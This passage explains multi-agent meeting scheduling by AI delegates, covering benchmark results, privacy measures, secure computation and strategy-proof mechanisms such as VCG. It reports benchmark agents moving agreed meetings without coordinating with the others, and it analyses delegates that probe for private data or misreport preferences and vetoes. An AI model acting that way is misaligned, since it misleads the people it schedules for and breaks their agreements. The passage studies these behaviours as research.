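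In 504 games played by teams of identical models, Zou and colleagues found 74 cases in which an agent moved an agreed meeting without coordinating with its other participants. For example, Ana's delegate might change her entry to Wednesday while Ben and Chloe still expect her on Tuesday. Qwen 3.6 Plus accounted for 33 of the cases. In 21 cases, a conflict over the same meeting returned in more than one round, and in one Qwen game a single displaced meeting caused three consecutive rounds to fail.

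That is about one uncoordinated move for every seven games, which is rare but would be serious in a real calendar. Some of the games included an agent that probed the others for private information, and the models were less capable than the best of late 2026, so newer delegates may do better. CalBench also keeps each principal's constraints fixed, so no agent learns halfway through a game that its principal has ruled out a day that was free or now cares more about an errand.

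*TradeWar* (2026) tests language-model agents that represent countries and negotiate tariffs and shares of trade. A simulation then carries out the terms. Both sides can accept a deal that breaks a binding constraint or promises more goods than a country can supply, and the simulation exposes these problems after the agreement. They come from constraints the deal failed to respect, rather than constraints that changed later.

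Tests that change a principal's veto or preferences in the middle of a negotiation appear to be rare. The friends' example would make a simple test. After all three delegates had confirmed Tuesday, the tester would tell only Ana's delegate that she could no longer come. The score could depend on whether Ana's delegate told both of the others, whether all three calendars showed the new date on Wednesday, and how many other appointments the delegates moved. The test would be harder if Ben's Wednesday were already full.

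## What the messages reveal and how to reveal less

When the trade fair takes up Ana's Tuesday, her delegate has to tell the others that she can no longer come. Joint search, offers and repairs all work by sending facts like this to other people's agents. A burglar could use even a harmless-looking schedule to find out when a house will be empty, and a colleague may start to wonder why Ben is never free on Mondays. A delegate should therefore consider how much a protocol reveals, and whether a different one would lead to the same agreement while revealing less.

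Léauté and Faltings (2013), in *Protecting Privacy through Distributed Computation in Multi-agent Decision Making*, distinguish four kinds of privacy:

- *Agent privacy* covers who is taking part. Suppose a chief executive is arranging one meeting with a journalist and another with the head of a different company. If the journalist finds out about the other participant, she may guess that the companies plan to merge.
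- *Topology privacy* covers which variables and constraints exist. An airline that has a constraint involving a particular airport probably plans to fly there, whatever the details of the constraint.
- *Constraint privacy* covers the content of the constraints, such as Ana's costs and vetoes.
- *Decision privacy* covers the values that the agents finally choose. Everyone in a meeting has to know its time, but other people don't.

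When three friends arrange a single meeting, constraint privacy matters most, because they all know who is coming and will all learn the day. The other kinds of privacy matter when meetings overlap. If Ana and Chloe also arrange a meeting without Ben, and DPOP sends the numbers through Ben's delegate, the delegate learns that this second meeting exists. That breaks topology privacy even if the delegate can't read the numbers.

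### Measuring what an observer learns

Researchers have mostly measured constraint privacy. *Valuations of Possible States (VPS)* (Maheswaran, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) starts from all the states a person could be in, such as all possible rows of costs. An observer assigns a probability to each state and revises these probabilities as messages arrive. The person puts a value on what the observer believes, and privacy loss is the drop in that value. People sometimes want others to know their constraints, as when a vegetarian orders lunch with a group.

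VPS is therefore a family of measures, with one for each way of valuing beliefs. Zou and colleagues use a simple version:

VPS = Σ |*bₖ* − 0.5|

The sum runs over the slots, and *bₖ* is the observer's belief, from 0 to 1, that slot *k* is occupied. A belief of 0.5 means the observer has no idea. Each slot the observer becomes certain about adds 0.5 to the sum.

For the three friends, let *bₖ* be the belief that a person can make day *k*. If Ben's delegate sends its full cost list to Ana's, Ana's delegate becomes certain about four days, for a total of 2.0. If Ana's delegate proposes Monday and then Tuesday, it learns about only two of Ben's days and two of Chloe's, for a total of 1.0 per person. Ben's and Chloe's delegates also learn that Ana can make both days. Chloe's delegate accepted Monday, so it can work out that Ben refused it.

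This formula counts only whether a day is possible and ignores differences in cost between possible days. Suppose each cost is a whole number from 0 to 5 or a veto. Ana then has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible rows for four days. The table shows how many of these rows an observer still can't rule out after different messages from her delegate.

| Ana's delegate sends | Zou and colleagues' VPS | Rows still possible | Information revealed |
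|---|---|---|---|
| Offers of Monday and Tuesday, in calendar order | 1.0 | 1,764 | 0.4 bits |
| Offers of Monday and Tuesday, in order of preference | 1.0 | 329 | 2.9 bits |
| "Yes" or "no" for all four days | 2.0 | 216 | 3.5 bits |
| The full cost list | 2.0 | 1 | 11.2 bits |

If the delegate offers days in calendar order, an observer learns nothing about Ana's preferences from the order of its offers. If it starts with her favourite day and works down, the observer learns that Monday suits her at least as well as Tuesday, and Tuesday at least as well as the other two days. This rules out many more rows, but the formula gives 1.0 in both cases.

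The last column counts one bit each time the number of possible rows halves. In 2004, Franzin, Rossi, Freuder and Wallace used a similar measure for individual slots, according to Maheswaran and colleagues. Savaux and colleagues report that Wallace and Freuder counted how many of a participant's possible availabilities an action eliminated.

The formula also understates what DPOP reveals, because it gives the exact costs that Chloe's delegate sends to Ben's no more weight than four yes-or-no answers.

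The formula has two other practical limits. It starts from 0.5 no matter what the observer already knew, so it adds 0.5 for Ana's Monday even if her shared office calendar already shows that she is free. It also leaves out reasons, so a refusal that mentions Ben's father gets the same score as one that gives no reason. Zou and colleagues therefore check separately for such personal details.

### Spreading the work is not enough

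Privacy is a common argument for splitting work among several agents instead of giving one agent all the data. Maheswaran and colleagues tested this argument by comparing two distributed algorithms with a central solver. Three people had to schedule two meetings, one for all of them and one for two of them, in a calendar of three to seven slots. Everyone knew the value of each meeting, but how much each person wanted to keep a slot free was private.

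Three people form six pairs of an observer and a person observed. If one participant's agent acts as the central solver, it learns everything about the other two, and the other agents learn nothing. The average privacy loss across the six pairs is therefore 2/6, or one third. In IMAP, Ana's delegate is the central solver.

Both distributed algorithms did worse. In OptAPO, agents begin by sending their constraints to their neighbours, which reveals everything in four of the six pairs, so the loss is at least two thirds. In SynchBB, agents form a chain and pass partial schedules and costs along it in both directions. SynchBB's loss was well above one third on five of Maheswaran and colleagues' six measures.

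The size of the privacy loss depended heavily on how it was measured. For the same SynchBB messages, one measure put the loss at 0.45 to 0.6 and another at 0.7 to 0.9. The measure most favourable to SynchBB was the chance that an observer could guess a person's entire schedule. By that measure, an observer who narrows 10,000 possible schedules down to 20 causes a loss of only 5%, although most people would probably feel they had lost much more.

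*Experimental analysis of privacy loss in DCOP algorithms* (Greenstadt, Pearce and colleagues, 2005) reports better results for newer algorithms. In seven small scheduling problems with three or four people, ADOPT and DPOP lost on average less than half as much privacy as a central solver. SynchBB was again often worse than the central solver, which the researchers attribute to its sending costs both up and down the chain.

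However, these figures apply to agents that draw only simple conclusions from the messages. The researchers also tested DPOP against a more determined observer by running the algorithm on every possible combination of private data and keeping the combinations that would have produced the messages an agent received. This took several days instead of several hours, and it removed DPOP's advantage, as the privacy loss was now similar to the central solver's or worse.

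The researchers could not run the same test on ADOPT, because its agents work at their own pace and start from random values. This gives some privacy protection, since an agent often can't tell whose costs a number includes. In one problem, ADOPT's privacy loss was 0.18 when agents lacked this information and 0.28 when they had it. A small programming choice can reveal it. For example, if a program adds the same large constant for each valuation in a total, anyone who receives the total can estimate how many valuations it contains.

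How much an agent lost also depended on its position in the chain. The agent at the bottom always lost the most, and the one at the top lost nothing by this measure. In the friends' chain, Chloe would be at the bottom every time and Ana at the top. Changing the order from one meeting to the next would spread the loss more evenly.

How well decentralization protects privacy therefore depends on what each recipient can infer from the messages. But decentralization makes it harder for one agent to learn everything. Greenstadt and colleagues found that the agent that learned the most with any distributed algorithm still learned less than the central solver's agent, which knows everyone's data.

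### Putting a price on each disclosure

The measures above usually treat all days alike, but people care more about some facts than others. Ben may not mind everyone knowing about his Thursday but may want to keep his Mondays to himself. In *Distributed Private Constraint Optimization Problem*, Silaghi, Doshi and colleagues proposed adding the loss of privacy to the cost of the solution. Savaux and colleagues developed this idea into the *utilitarian DCOP*, which gives each agent a penalty for each piece of private information it reveals.

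An ordinary DCOP can't include these privacy losses in its cost functions, because it counts the cost of a day once, and only if the friends choose that day. The friends lose privacy as soon as a delegate proposes a day, even if they later choose a different one. Proposing more days can therefore improve the schedule, but it can't reduce the privacy loss and may add to it.

The three students choosing between London, Madrid and Rome show how an agent can weigh the two. They would rather not reveal their travel costs, because others could use them to work out where they live. The table gives each student's travel cost in dollars, followed by the value the student places on keeping it private.

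| Student from | London | Madrid | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 70 + 80 | 230 + 20 | 270 + 40 |
| Berlin | 120 + 100 | 400 + 30 | 190 + 10 |
| Brussels | 40 + 80 | 280 + 30 | 230 + 10 |

Suppose the agents use a version of the distributed stochastic algorithm and start with random proposals. The Paris and Berlin students' agents propose London. The Brussels student's agent proposes Rome, which has a travel cost of 230 and a privacy price of 10, for a total of 240. If the Brussels agent also proposed London, it would have revealed two places. It does not know which one the group will choose, so it averages their travel costs and adds both privacy prices: (230 + 40)/2 + 10 + 80 = 225. This is less than 240, so it switches to London.

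The Paris agent considers Madrid but keeps London, because revealing a second place would raise its total from 150 to 250. The Berlin agent also keeps London, so the group has agreed. The students have revealed information priced at 270 dollars. If they had all revealed all their travel costs, the price would have been 400 dollars.

Savaux and colleagues tested the approach on 50 random scheduling problems at each setting, with ten agents and ten possible times. The approach reduced the loss of privacy and hardly affected the schedules. The average solution cost per agent stayed at 5.11 with the distributed stochastic algorithm and rose from 4.33 to 4.55 with another local method. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best schedule, so these results don't show how much privacy an agent could keep while still finding it.

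Putting a price on disclosures also lets an agent decide when to stop searching for an agreement. *Distributed Constraint Problems for Utilitarian Agents with Privacy Concerns, Recast as POMDPs* (Savaux, Vion and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a professor and two students try to meet at 8 a.m., 10 a.m. or 2 p.m. One student has a second job at 10 and would give up 2,000 dollars to hide being unavailable then. An agreement is worth 5,000 dollars to each student and 4,000 to the professor. But each time is impossible for one of them, so they gain nothing from what they reveal. In an earlier framework described in the paper, an agent can stop searching once further disclosures would cost more than it expects to gain from an agreement.

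The main difficulty is putting a number on the harm from each disclosure. People already struggle to do this for inconvenience, and the harm also depends on who receives the information and what else they know. Two facts can be harmless separately but revealing together, so adding their separate estimates would understate the total harm.

### Adding costs without showing them

Instead of deciding which costs to reveal, the delegates can calculate the group's totals while keeping all the individual costs secret. A *secure sum* does this with random numbers:

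1. Each delegate splits its cost for a day into three random shares that add up to the cost. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other delegates.
2. Each delegate adds up the three shares it now has and publishes the result.
3. The three published results add up to the group's total for that day.

The next table does this for Tuesday. The arithmetic keeps only the last three digits, so 1,002 counts as 2.

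| | Share for Ana's delegate | Share for Ben's delegate | Share for Chloe's delegate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 613 | 207 | 182 | 2 |
| Ben | 455 | 318 | 231 | 4 |
| Chloe | 90 | 744 | 167 | 1 |
| **Published sum** | 158 | 269 | 580 | 7 |

Ben's delegate receives 207 from Ana's. On its own, this number is equally likely whether Ana's cost is 0, 2 or 5, because her delegate adjusts the other shares to match. The friends learn the total cost, 7, but not the individual costs of 2, 4 and 1.

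A veto must also be expressed as a number. If it counts as 100, the totals for the four days are 101, 7, 9 and 102, so Tuesday wins with the lowest total. But the totals reveal more than the delegates need to know. Monday's total shows that exactly one person refused that day. Each delegate can also subtract its own figures from the totals to find the sum of the other two people's figures.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
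|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group total | 101 | 7 | 9 | 102 |
| Left after Ana subtracts her costs | 101 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Left after Ben subtracts his | 1 | 3 | 8 | 102 |
| Left after Chloe subtracts hers | 100 | 6 | 6 | 100 |

Ben's delegate knows that the one refusal on Monday was its own, so it learns that Monday would have cost Ana and Chloe a combined 1. Chloe's delegate learns that one of the other two refused Monday and the other had a cost of 0, and likewise for Thursday. Ana's delegate ends up with the same numbers as in DPOP. The improvement over DPOP is that Ben's delegate no longer sees Chloe's separate costs.

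Encoding each veto as a random number hides a little more. If the number can be anything from 100 to 499 and Ben's delegate picks 347, Monday's total is 348. Ana's delegate can't tell whether one or two people refused, but Ben's delegate can still subtract the 347 it chose.

A secure sum protects nothing when only two people take part, because each can subtract their own cost from the total to get the other's. This is a serious limit, since many of a delegate's negotiations will be with a single counterpart.

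### Revealing only the winning day

The friends only need to know which day has the lowest total. *Secure multiparty computation* lets several parties calculate an agreed function of their private data and learn nothing except the result. The secure sum is a simple example. To choose a day, the delegates can leave each day's total split into shares, compare two totals at a time without reconstructing either, and announce only the day with the lowest total.

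These comparisons can be fast. *A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) reports timings for a method of comparing two secret sums, run on machines in one data centre. Each comparison took about 7 milliseconds with five parties and 139 milliseconds with 19. Most of that time went on preparation that the parties can do before they know their inputs. At that speed, five delegates could find the best of 100 half-hour slots in 99 comparisons, or about 0.7 seconds. Phones on a mobile network would take longer, but still much less than the hour a principal may take to answer a question.

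The individual comparisons may need protection too. If the delegates compare Monday with Tuesday and later choose Wednesday, the first result reveals which of the two losing days ranked higher. They can avoid this by keeping each comparison's result secret until the end.

The table shows what Ana's and Ben's delegates learn about the other two friends when the outcome is Tuesday and Ana's delegate starts the process. It leaves out conclusions they could draw from the outcome itself.

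| Protocol | Ana's delegate learns | Ben's delegate learns |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost lists (IMAP) | Both rows | Only the day |
| Offers in calendar order | Both friends' answers for Monday and Tuesday | Ana can make Monday and Tuesday, Chloe can make Tuesday |
| DPOP | The sum of the other two rows | Chloe's row |
| Secure sum | The sum of the other two rows | The sum of the other two rows |
| Secure comparison | Only the day | Only the day |

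CalBench's reference protocols all use readable messages, so they can protect privacy only by sending less, which often leads to a worse schedule. Secure comparison avoids this trade-off for a single meeting, since it finds the same day as IMAP. It requires more computation, and every delegate must run compatible software. It also protects privacy only if the delegates don't also discuss their principals' calendars in ordinary messages.

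### Secure constraint satisfaction

Léauté and Faltings recount that several groups had designed methods like this by the early 2000s. In 2001, Herlea and colleagues showed how people could securely check whether everyone is available at a given time without a server. In 2002, Yokoo, Suzuki and Hirayama solved general constraint problems by spreading encrypted data over several servers. Their method protects constraints and decisions, but somebody has to provide the servers.

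Silaghi's MPC-DisCSP4 needs no servers. Each agent marks every candidate solution 1 if it satisfies the agent's constraints and 0 if it does not. For Monday to Thursday, Ana's list is (1, 1, 1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1, 1, 1) and Chloe's is (1, 1, 1, 1). The agents split these numbers into secret shares and multiply the lists entry by entry. The result, which nobody sees, is (0, 1, 1, 0), with a 1 for each day everyone can make.

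The agents must then choose one of these days without revealing the others. If they took the first 1 on the list, everyone would learn that each earlier day was impossible for someone. The agents therefore jointly shuffle the list in secret, pick a 1, and reverse the shuffle. The method ignores costs, so Tuesday and Wednesday are equally likely to be chosen.

It has two serious weaknesses. Half of the agents can reconstruct everyone's data if they work together, so if there are only two agents, neither is protected from the other. The lists also grow very quickly. Five meetings with eight possible times each have 8⁵ = 32,768 candidate solutions, and the agents have to process all of them.

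### Private versions of DPOP

Léauté and Faltings wanted to protect privacy in larger problems without checking every candidate. They started from DPOP, partly because its running time does not depend on how strict the constraints are. Search algorithms often take longer when few solutions exist, so an observer could estimate how busy people are by timing the search.

Their first version, P-DPOP, disguises the tables with codenames and random numbers. Suppose again that Ana and Chloe's second meeting adds a dimension to the table that Chloe's delegate sends through Ben's delegate. First, Ana's delegate gives Chloe's a codename for that meeting and a different random number for each possible day. Chloe's delegate then uses the codename in its table and adds each day's random number to the entries for that day.

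Ben's delegate can still do its part of the calculation, because it only compares entries that contain the same random number. But it can't tell what the codename stands for or which of the disguised days has lower costs. Ana's delegate subtracts the random numbers when it receives the table.

This disguise needs a direct link between Ana's and Chloe's delegates. For the friends' first meeting, the chain has no such link, so Ben's delegate can still see which days Chloe can make. Two further versions remove more of the leaks:

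- P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP repeats the calculation with a different variable at the top each time. Only the agent at the top learns a value, so no choices travel down the tree.
- P²-DPOP also encrypts the numbers in the tables. Agents can combine the encrypted numbers without reading them, and all the agents have to cooperate to decrypt a result.

Léauté and Faltings prove the following guarantees. They concern problems with only vetoes, but the methods also extend to costs.

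| Algorithm | Agent privacy | Topology privacy | Constraint privacy | Decision privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-DPOP | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| P<sup>3/2</sup>-DPOP | Full | Partial | Partial | Full |
| P²-DPOP | Full | Partial | Full | Full |
| MPC-DisCSP4 | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |

These guarantees also address a criticism of DPOP. Greenstadt and colleagues found that arranging agents in a tree revealed more than arranging them in a chain, because an agent near the top receives totals for smaller groups. Léauté and Faltings reply that this assumes everyone knows the shape of the tree. If agents know only their own neighbours, they cannot tell how many people's data a total contains.

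Methods with stronger privacy guarantees take much longer to run. In one test, the researchers scheduled two-person meetings among three people, with eight possible times. Within the ten-minute limit, the two methods with stronger guarantees, P²-DPOP and MPC-DisCSP4, could solve problems with up to four meetings, while P-DPOP could solve problems with six, the largest number tested. P-DPOP was 10 to 100 times faster than those two methods and only slightly slower than ordinary DPOP.

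Today's computers are faster than those of 2013, but the work grows exponentially with the induced width, so they can handle only a few more meetings. A delegate can reasonably use full encryption to arrange one sensitive meeting. To schedule a whole week, it would probably have to use P-DPOP or settle the meetings one at a time with the other delegates.

Other algorithms, such as Max-Sum, also have private versions. *Privacy Preserving Implementation of the Max-Sum Algorithm and its Variants* presents *P-Max-Sum*, which combines secret shares with encryption. The algorithm protects topology, constraints and decisions, and can also protect the participants' identities if the agents make a single call to a trusted coordinator.

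### When delegates combine what they know

Most of these methods assume that agents don't share what they learn. If Ana's and Chloe's delegates share their costs after a secure sum, they can subtract both from Tuesday's total to get Ben's: 7 − 2 − 1 = 4. According to Maheswaran and colleagues, Silaghi and Mitra proposed measuring privacy by the size of the smallest group that can work out a person's exact costs. By this measure, Ben scores 1 with IMAP, because Ana's delegate already has his row, and 2 with a secure sum.

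Tassa and colleagues designed their algorithm, PC-SyncBB, to resist such coalitions. It is a private form of SynchBB. In SynchBB, agents extend a partial schedule one variable at a time and abandon it once its cost is no lower than that of the best complete schedule so far. In PC-SyncBB, no agent sees either schedule's cost. When two agents share a constraint, each holds one random share of its cost. The agents use the secure comparison described above to learn only whether the partial schedule still has the lower cost. Each agent also tries its options in a secret random order, so the others cannot tell which option it has reached.

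The protection holds as long as fewer than half of the agents collude. A group of five can therefore withstand two colluding agents, but in a group of three, two are a majority, so Ben has no guarantee against Ana's and Chloe's delegates. Larger groups get more protection but are harder to schedule.

In Tassa and colleagues' tests, an earlier private version of SynchBB, which is safe only if agents do not collude, was about 100 times slower than the ordinary algorithm, and PC-SyncBB was about 100 times slower again. About a tenth of PC-SyncBB's running time went on work that has to wait for the agents' data. Tassa and colleagues consider PC-SyncBB practical for problems of moderate size. Their random test problems had five to nine agents with six options each.

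None of these algorithms protects principals from a company that runs all their delegates, as Instinct would if all three friends used it. If the company's servers do the calculations, it has every share and every key. The costs would stay hidden from the company only if the shares stayed on the principals' own devices or with independent providers.

### What the outcome itself reveals

Even under a perfect protocol, participants have to learn which day was chosen. Léauté and Faltings use the term *semi-private information* for whatever a participant can infer from its own data and its own part of the solution. They exclude it from their guarantees because no algorithm can hide it.

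Suppose the friends use secure comparison and learn only that Tuesday won. Everyone then knows that all three can make Tuesday. Ben's delegate can infer more, because it knows his costs for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 4, 1 and 0. Since Tuesday has the lowest total, Ana and Chloe's combined cost must be at least 3 higher on Wednesday than on Tuesday, and at least 4 higher on Thursday. If the friends meet every week and Ben's costs vary, each result gives his delegate another set of limits on Ana and Chloe's combined cost.

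Choosing at random among the possible days, as MPC-DisCSP4 does, would hide these preferences. Ben's delegate could then conclude only that Ana and Chloe can both make Tuesday. But the group would end up with Wednesday half the time, and its average total would rise from 7 to 8. *Differentially Private Multi-Agent Constraint Optimization* applies a more refined form of randomness to DCOPs to provide *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of what others see.

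A failed negotiation also reveals information. If three people find no common day, each learns that on every day they were free, at least one of the others was not. If there are only two people, each learns that the other was unavailable on all of those days.

A curious delegate can exploit this by entering false vetoes. To find out whether Ana and Chloe are both free on Thursday, Ben's delegate could veto the other three days. The protocol would then either choose Thursday or report that no day is possible. Encryption cannot prevent this, because it hides the inputs without checking whether they are true. Ben risks having to attend on Thursday if the others are free, but the risk is small if he can easily cancel.

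## False reports and rules that make honesty pay

A delegate can use false vetoes to spy on other people's calendars, but the more obvious reason to report falsely is to get a better day. In the DPOP example, Ben's delegate moved the meeting to Wednesday by reporting 7 for Tuesday instead of 4, which left him 3 better off but the group 2 worse off. A *misreport* is a false statement of a preference, cost or veto made to get a better outcome.

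A false veto on Tuesday gives Ben the same result with less effort. His delegate has to guess how close the totals are to choose a misleading number, since reporting 5 would change nothing, but a veto removes Tuesday whatever the others report. The others also cannot tell a false veto from a genuine one, which makes it hard to challenge.

However, Ana's delegate can answer by falsely vetoing Wednesday, which leaves no day to meet. As before, the table assumes that not meeting has a cost of 6 for each friend.

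| | Ana's delegate is honest | Ana's delegate vetoes Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben's delegate is honest** | Tuesday: Ana 2, Ben 4, Chloe 1 | Tuesday: Ana 2, Ben 4, Chloe 1 |
| **Ben's delegate vetoes Tuesday** | Wednesday: Ana 5, Ben 1, Chloe 3 | No meeting: 6 each |

Ana's veto gains her nothing if Ben's delegate is honest anyway, and it helps her only if his delegate learns of it before answering. Ben's delegate should then give way to save the meeting, as with the last offer before a deadline, so each delegate has a reason to be stubborn early. Ephrati, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1994), in *A Non-manipulable Meeting Scheduling System*, compare this to the game of chicken, since each user wants to be inflexible and counts on the others to give way. If neither gives way, the group's total is 18 instead of 7, and Chloe, whose delegate told the truth, loses the most.

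### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The friends could avoid this with a *strategy-proof* rule, under which no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. But Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that few such rules exist. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers any rule that chooses one of three or more outcomes, where each outcome can win and participants may rank the outcomes in any order. Such a rule can be strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one participant's favourite always wins.

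Gibbard's version also covers procedures in which agents report costs instead of rankings or bargain over several rounds. In some situations, agents can therefore manipulate the lowest total, the average with a threshold and the slot-by-slot offers described earlier.

A dictatorship would not suit the friends either. If Ana always decided, she would pick Monday, when Ben can't come. If she could choose only among days the others say they can make, she would no longer be a dictator, and false vetoes would work again. Ben's delegate could falsely veto Tuesday so that she would choose Wednesday.

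The theorem does not apply in every case. With only two options, for example, a majority vote is strategy-proof. If the friends could verify that Monday and Thursday were impossible, they could vote between Tuesday and Wednesday, and Ana and Chloe would outvote Ben in favour of Tuesday. But a majority vote does not account for how strongly people feel. Tuesday would still win if its cost to Ben were 8, even though its total cost would be 11 and Wednesday's would be 9.

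Another solution is to limit the preferences that people can have. If each friend had one favourite day and liked other days less the further they were from it, the group could pick the middle of the three favourites, and nobody could gain by lying. Chloe doesn't fit this pattern, because she prefers Thursday to Wednesday although Monday and Tuesday suit her best. The middle favourite can also be a day that somebody can't make, and here it could be Monday.

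Payments are a more general solution. If an outcome consists of a day and the amount each person pays, and everyone prefers to pay less, people's rankings of the outcomes are no longer arbitrary, so the theorem does not apply.

### Paying for the effect on others

The best-known rule with payments is the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* (VCG), which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. Everyone reports their costs, and the group takes the day with the lowest total. Each person then pays for the extra burden that their own preferences place on the others. Person *i* pays

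*pᵢ* = Σ *cⱼ*(*x*) − Σ *cⱼ*(*yᵢ*)

where both sums cover everyone except *i*. Here *cⱼ* is person *j*'s reported cost, *x* is the chosen day, and *yᵢ* is the day that would be best for the others if *i*'s costs did not count. For the three friends, with a cost of 1 worth one euro, the payments are as follows.

| | Best day for the other two | Their cost that day | Their cost on Tuesday | Payment |
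|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thursday | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | Monday | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Chloe | Tuesday or Wednesday | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If Ben is honest, he bears a cost of 4 on Tuesday and pays 2, for a total of 6. If his delegate reports 7 for Tuesday, the group meets on Wednesday, which has a cost of 8 for Ana and Chloe. Ben then pays 8 − 1 = 7 and bears his own cost of 1, for a total of 8, so the lie makes him 2 worse off. Falsely vetoing Tuesday gives the same result.

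This works because Ben cannot influence the amount that the formula subtracts, which depends only on what Ana's and Chloe's delegates report. In effect, he is charged 2 if the group picks Tuesday and 7 if it picks Wednesday. His reports can change which day the group picks but not the charge for each day. The best day for him is the one with the lowest sum of his true cost and the others' reported costs, and the group picks that day if he tells the truth. This holds even if Ana and Chloe lie.

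The payments also discourage people from inflating their numbers. If Ben's delegate doubled all his costs, Wednesday would win, as in the original example about scales, but Ben would now pay 7.

Other rules with the same guarantee are hard to find. *M-DPOP* (Petcu, Faltings and Parkes, 2008) cites a 1979 result by Roberts that the Groves mechanisms, the family that includes VCG, are the only non-trivial strategy-proof rules for general group choices. Other rules become possible if preferences have a known structure, for example if everyone prefers earlier meetings.

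### Why the friends might refuse to pay

People don't usually pay each other for meeting slots. Farhadi and Jennings (2021), in *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems*, note that money is unnatural or even prohibited in many group decisions, such as school admissions. Ben might reasonably be offended by a bill for 2 euros after accepting his least convenient possible day. His total cost of 6 equals his cost of having no meeting, so he gains nothing by taking part.

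The money also has to leave the group. Ana and Ben together pay 5, which raises the friends' total burden from 7 to 12, more than the 9 they would bear if they let Ben get Wednesday by misreporting. In some of the problems that Petcu and colleagues studied, the payments used up as much as 35% of the total benefit.

The friends cannot divide the 5 equally, because Ben could then increase his share. If his delegate reported 5 for Tuesday instead of 4, Tuesday would still win and Ben would still pay 2, but Ana's payment would rise from 3 to 4 and Chloe's from 0 to 1. The total would then grow from 5 to 7, and Ben's refund from 1.67 to 2.33. Researchers have designed refunds that return part of the money without creating this incentive. The friends could also give the money to a charity, provided none of them cares how much it receives.

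Two participants can still cheat if they work together. Suppose Ben's delegate reports 20 for Tuesday, and Chloe's reports 20 for both Monday and Tuesday. Wednesday wins easily. Neither Ben nor Chloe pays anything, because each one's lie makes Wednesday look like the best day for the rest of the group even when the other's report is left out.

| | Everyone honest | Ben and Chloe collude |
|---|---|---|
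| Ana's cost and payment | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Ben's cost and payment | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Chloe's cost and payment | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |

If Ben gives Chloe 3 in return, both end up better off than with honest reports, and Ana bears the loss. One person could do something similar by registering several agents under different names, so Petcu and colleagues assume that an outside system verifies identities.

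Honest reports also reduce privacy. Somebody has to calculate the payments from them, and even if the delegates do this with secure computation, the payments themselves reveal information. From his bill of 2, Ben learns that Tuesday is 2 worse for Ana and Chloe together than their best day. The guarantee does not account for any harm from such disclosures. In the example, honesty leaves Ben 2 better off than lying, so if revealing the truth about his Tuesday would embarrass him enough to outweigh that gain, he would be better off lying.

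### Points instead of money

Ephrati and Rosenschein had already explored VCG payments, which they call the Clarke tax, for automated agents in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (1991). With Zlotkin, they later adapted the tax to meetings inside an organisation and replaced money with *convenience points*. Users assign points to the times they like, and the system picks the time with the most points. It then deducts the tax from their balances and periodically gives everyone the same number of new points.

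In Ephrati and colleagues' example, three users have 5, 4 and 7 points and need a meeting on the same day. Higher numbers are better.

| | Morning | Midday | Evening | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| User 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| User 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 7 | 8 | 5 | |

Midday wins. User 3 prefers the morning and could get it by giving midday 0 points instead of 4. But the tax would then be 5, leaving a net gain of 7 − 5 = 2, compared with 4 − 1 = 3 for an honest report.

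Nobody can assign more points to a time than they have left. After this meeting, user 2 can assign at most 1 point to a time and user 3 at most 6, while user 1, who lost, still has all 5. Users who often get their way therefore lose influence over later meetings. An organisation can also give a manager's preferences more weight without rewarding lies, as long as it adjusts the tax to match.

Points make false vetoes harder only if the system controls who counts as available. In their first version, Ephrati and colleagues give the system direct access to every calendar and forbid users to limit the times for a meeting. In a more private version, the system issues a signed receipt for each meeting it schedules, and a user who claims to be busy has to show the receipt, or the slot stays on the list. This stops people from inventing meetings, but it would also stop Ben from keeping his Mondays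 free for his father, since he would have no receipt for that time. The guarantee is also weaker, because users do best by stating their availability honestly only if the others do the same.

The method suits an employer better than a group of friends, because an employer can require attendance, keep the accounts and prevent employees from trading points. Ephrati and colleagues warn that such trading would undermine the system.

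The proof also treats a point as worth the same as one unit of convenience at today's meeting, but points are useful only for influencing later meetings. If user 3 is leaving the firm tomorrow, the tax of 5 is harmless, and the lie raises the user's value from 4 to 7. Farhadi and Jennings likewise note that an agent in its last negotiation may not worry about spending its points. A user who expects a crucial meeting next week has the opposite incentive, to understate today's preferences and save points.

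### Meetings that arise over time

Crawford and Veloso (2004), in *Mechanism design for multi-agent meeting scheduling*, study scheduling when requests for meetings between different groups arrive over time and each agent's time preferences are private. A rule that makes honesty each agent's best choice for a single meeting may fail to do so over the whole series, because meetings directly affect one another.

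Suppose Ben expects a request tomorrow for another meeting, and having Tuesday free would save him 3 on it. With VCG payments, misreporting his preferences for the meeting being scheduled today gets him Wednesday, with a total burden of 8. The later saving reduces this to 5, which is less than the 6 he would bear by answering honestly about that meeting alone. Asking for preferences over entire schedules helps, because Ben's delegate can then say openly that it prefers a schedule with Tuesday free.

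Ephrati and colleagues include such a version, in which users assign points to complete schedules instead of single slots. The number of schedules grows too quickly for anyone to rate them all by hand. A delegate could calculate the ratings from its model of the principal, but only if it knew which meetings were coming.

Even then, if a delegate can declare a slot unavailable without proof, it can avoid an inconvenient meeting without misreporting how inconvenient it would be. Crawford and Veloso consider availability alongside time preferences and the value of each person's presence.

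### Making it pay to follow the algorithm

VCG relies on someone trustworthy to add up the costs. In DPOP the delegates do this themselves, which gives them more ways to cheat. Ben's delegate passes on the sum of his and Chloe's costs, so it could exaggerate hers as well as his. Petcu and colleagues also describe an agent that falsely announces that another meeting has taken the 9 a.m. slot, to force this one to 2 p.m.

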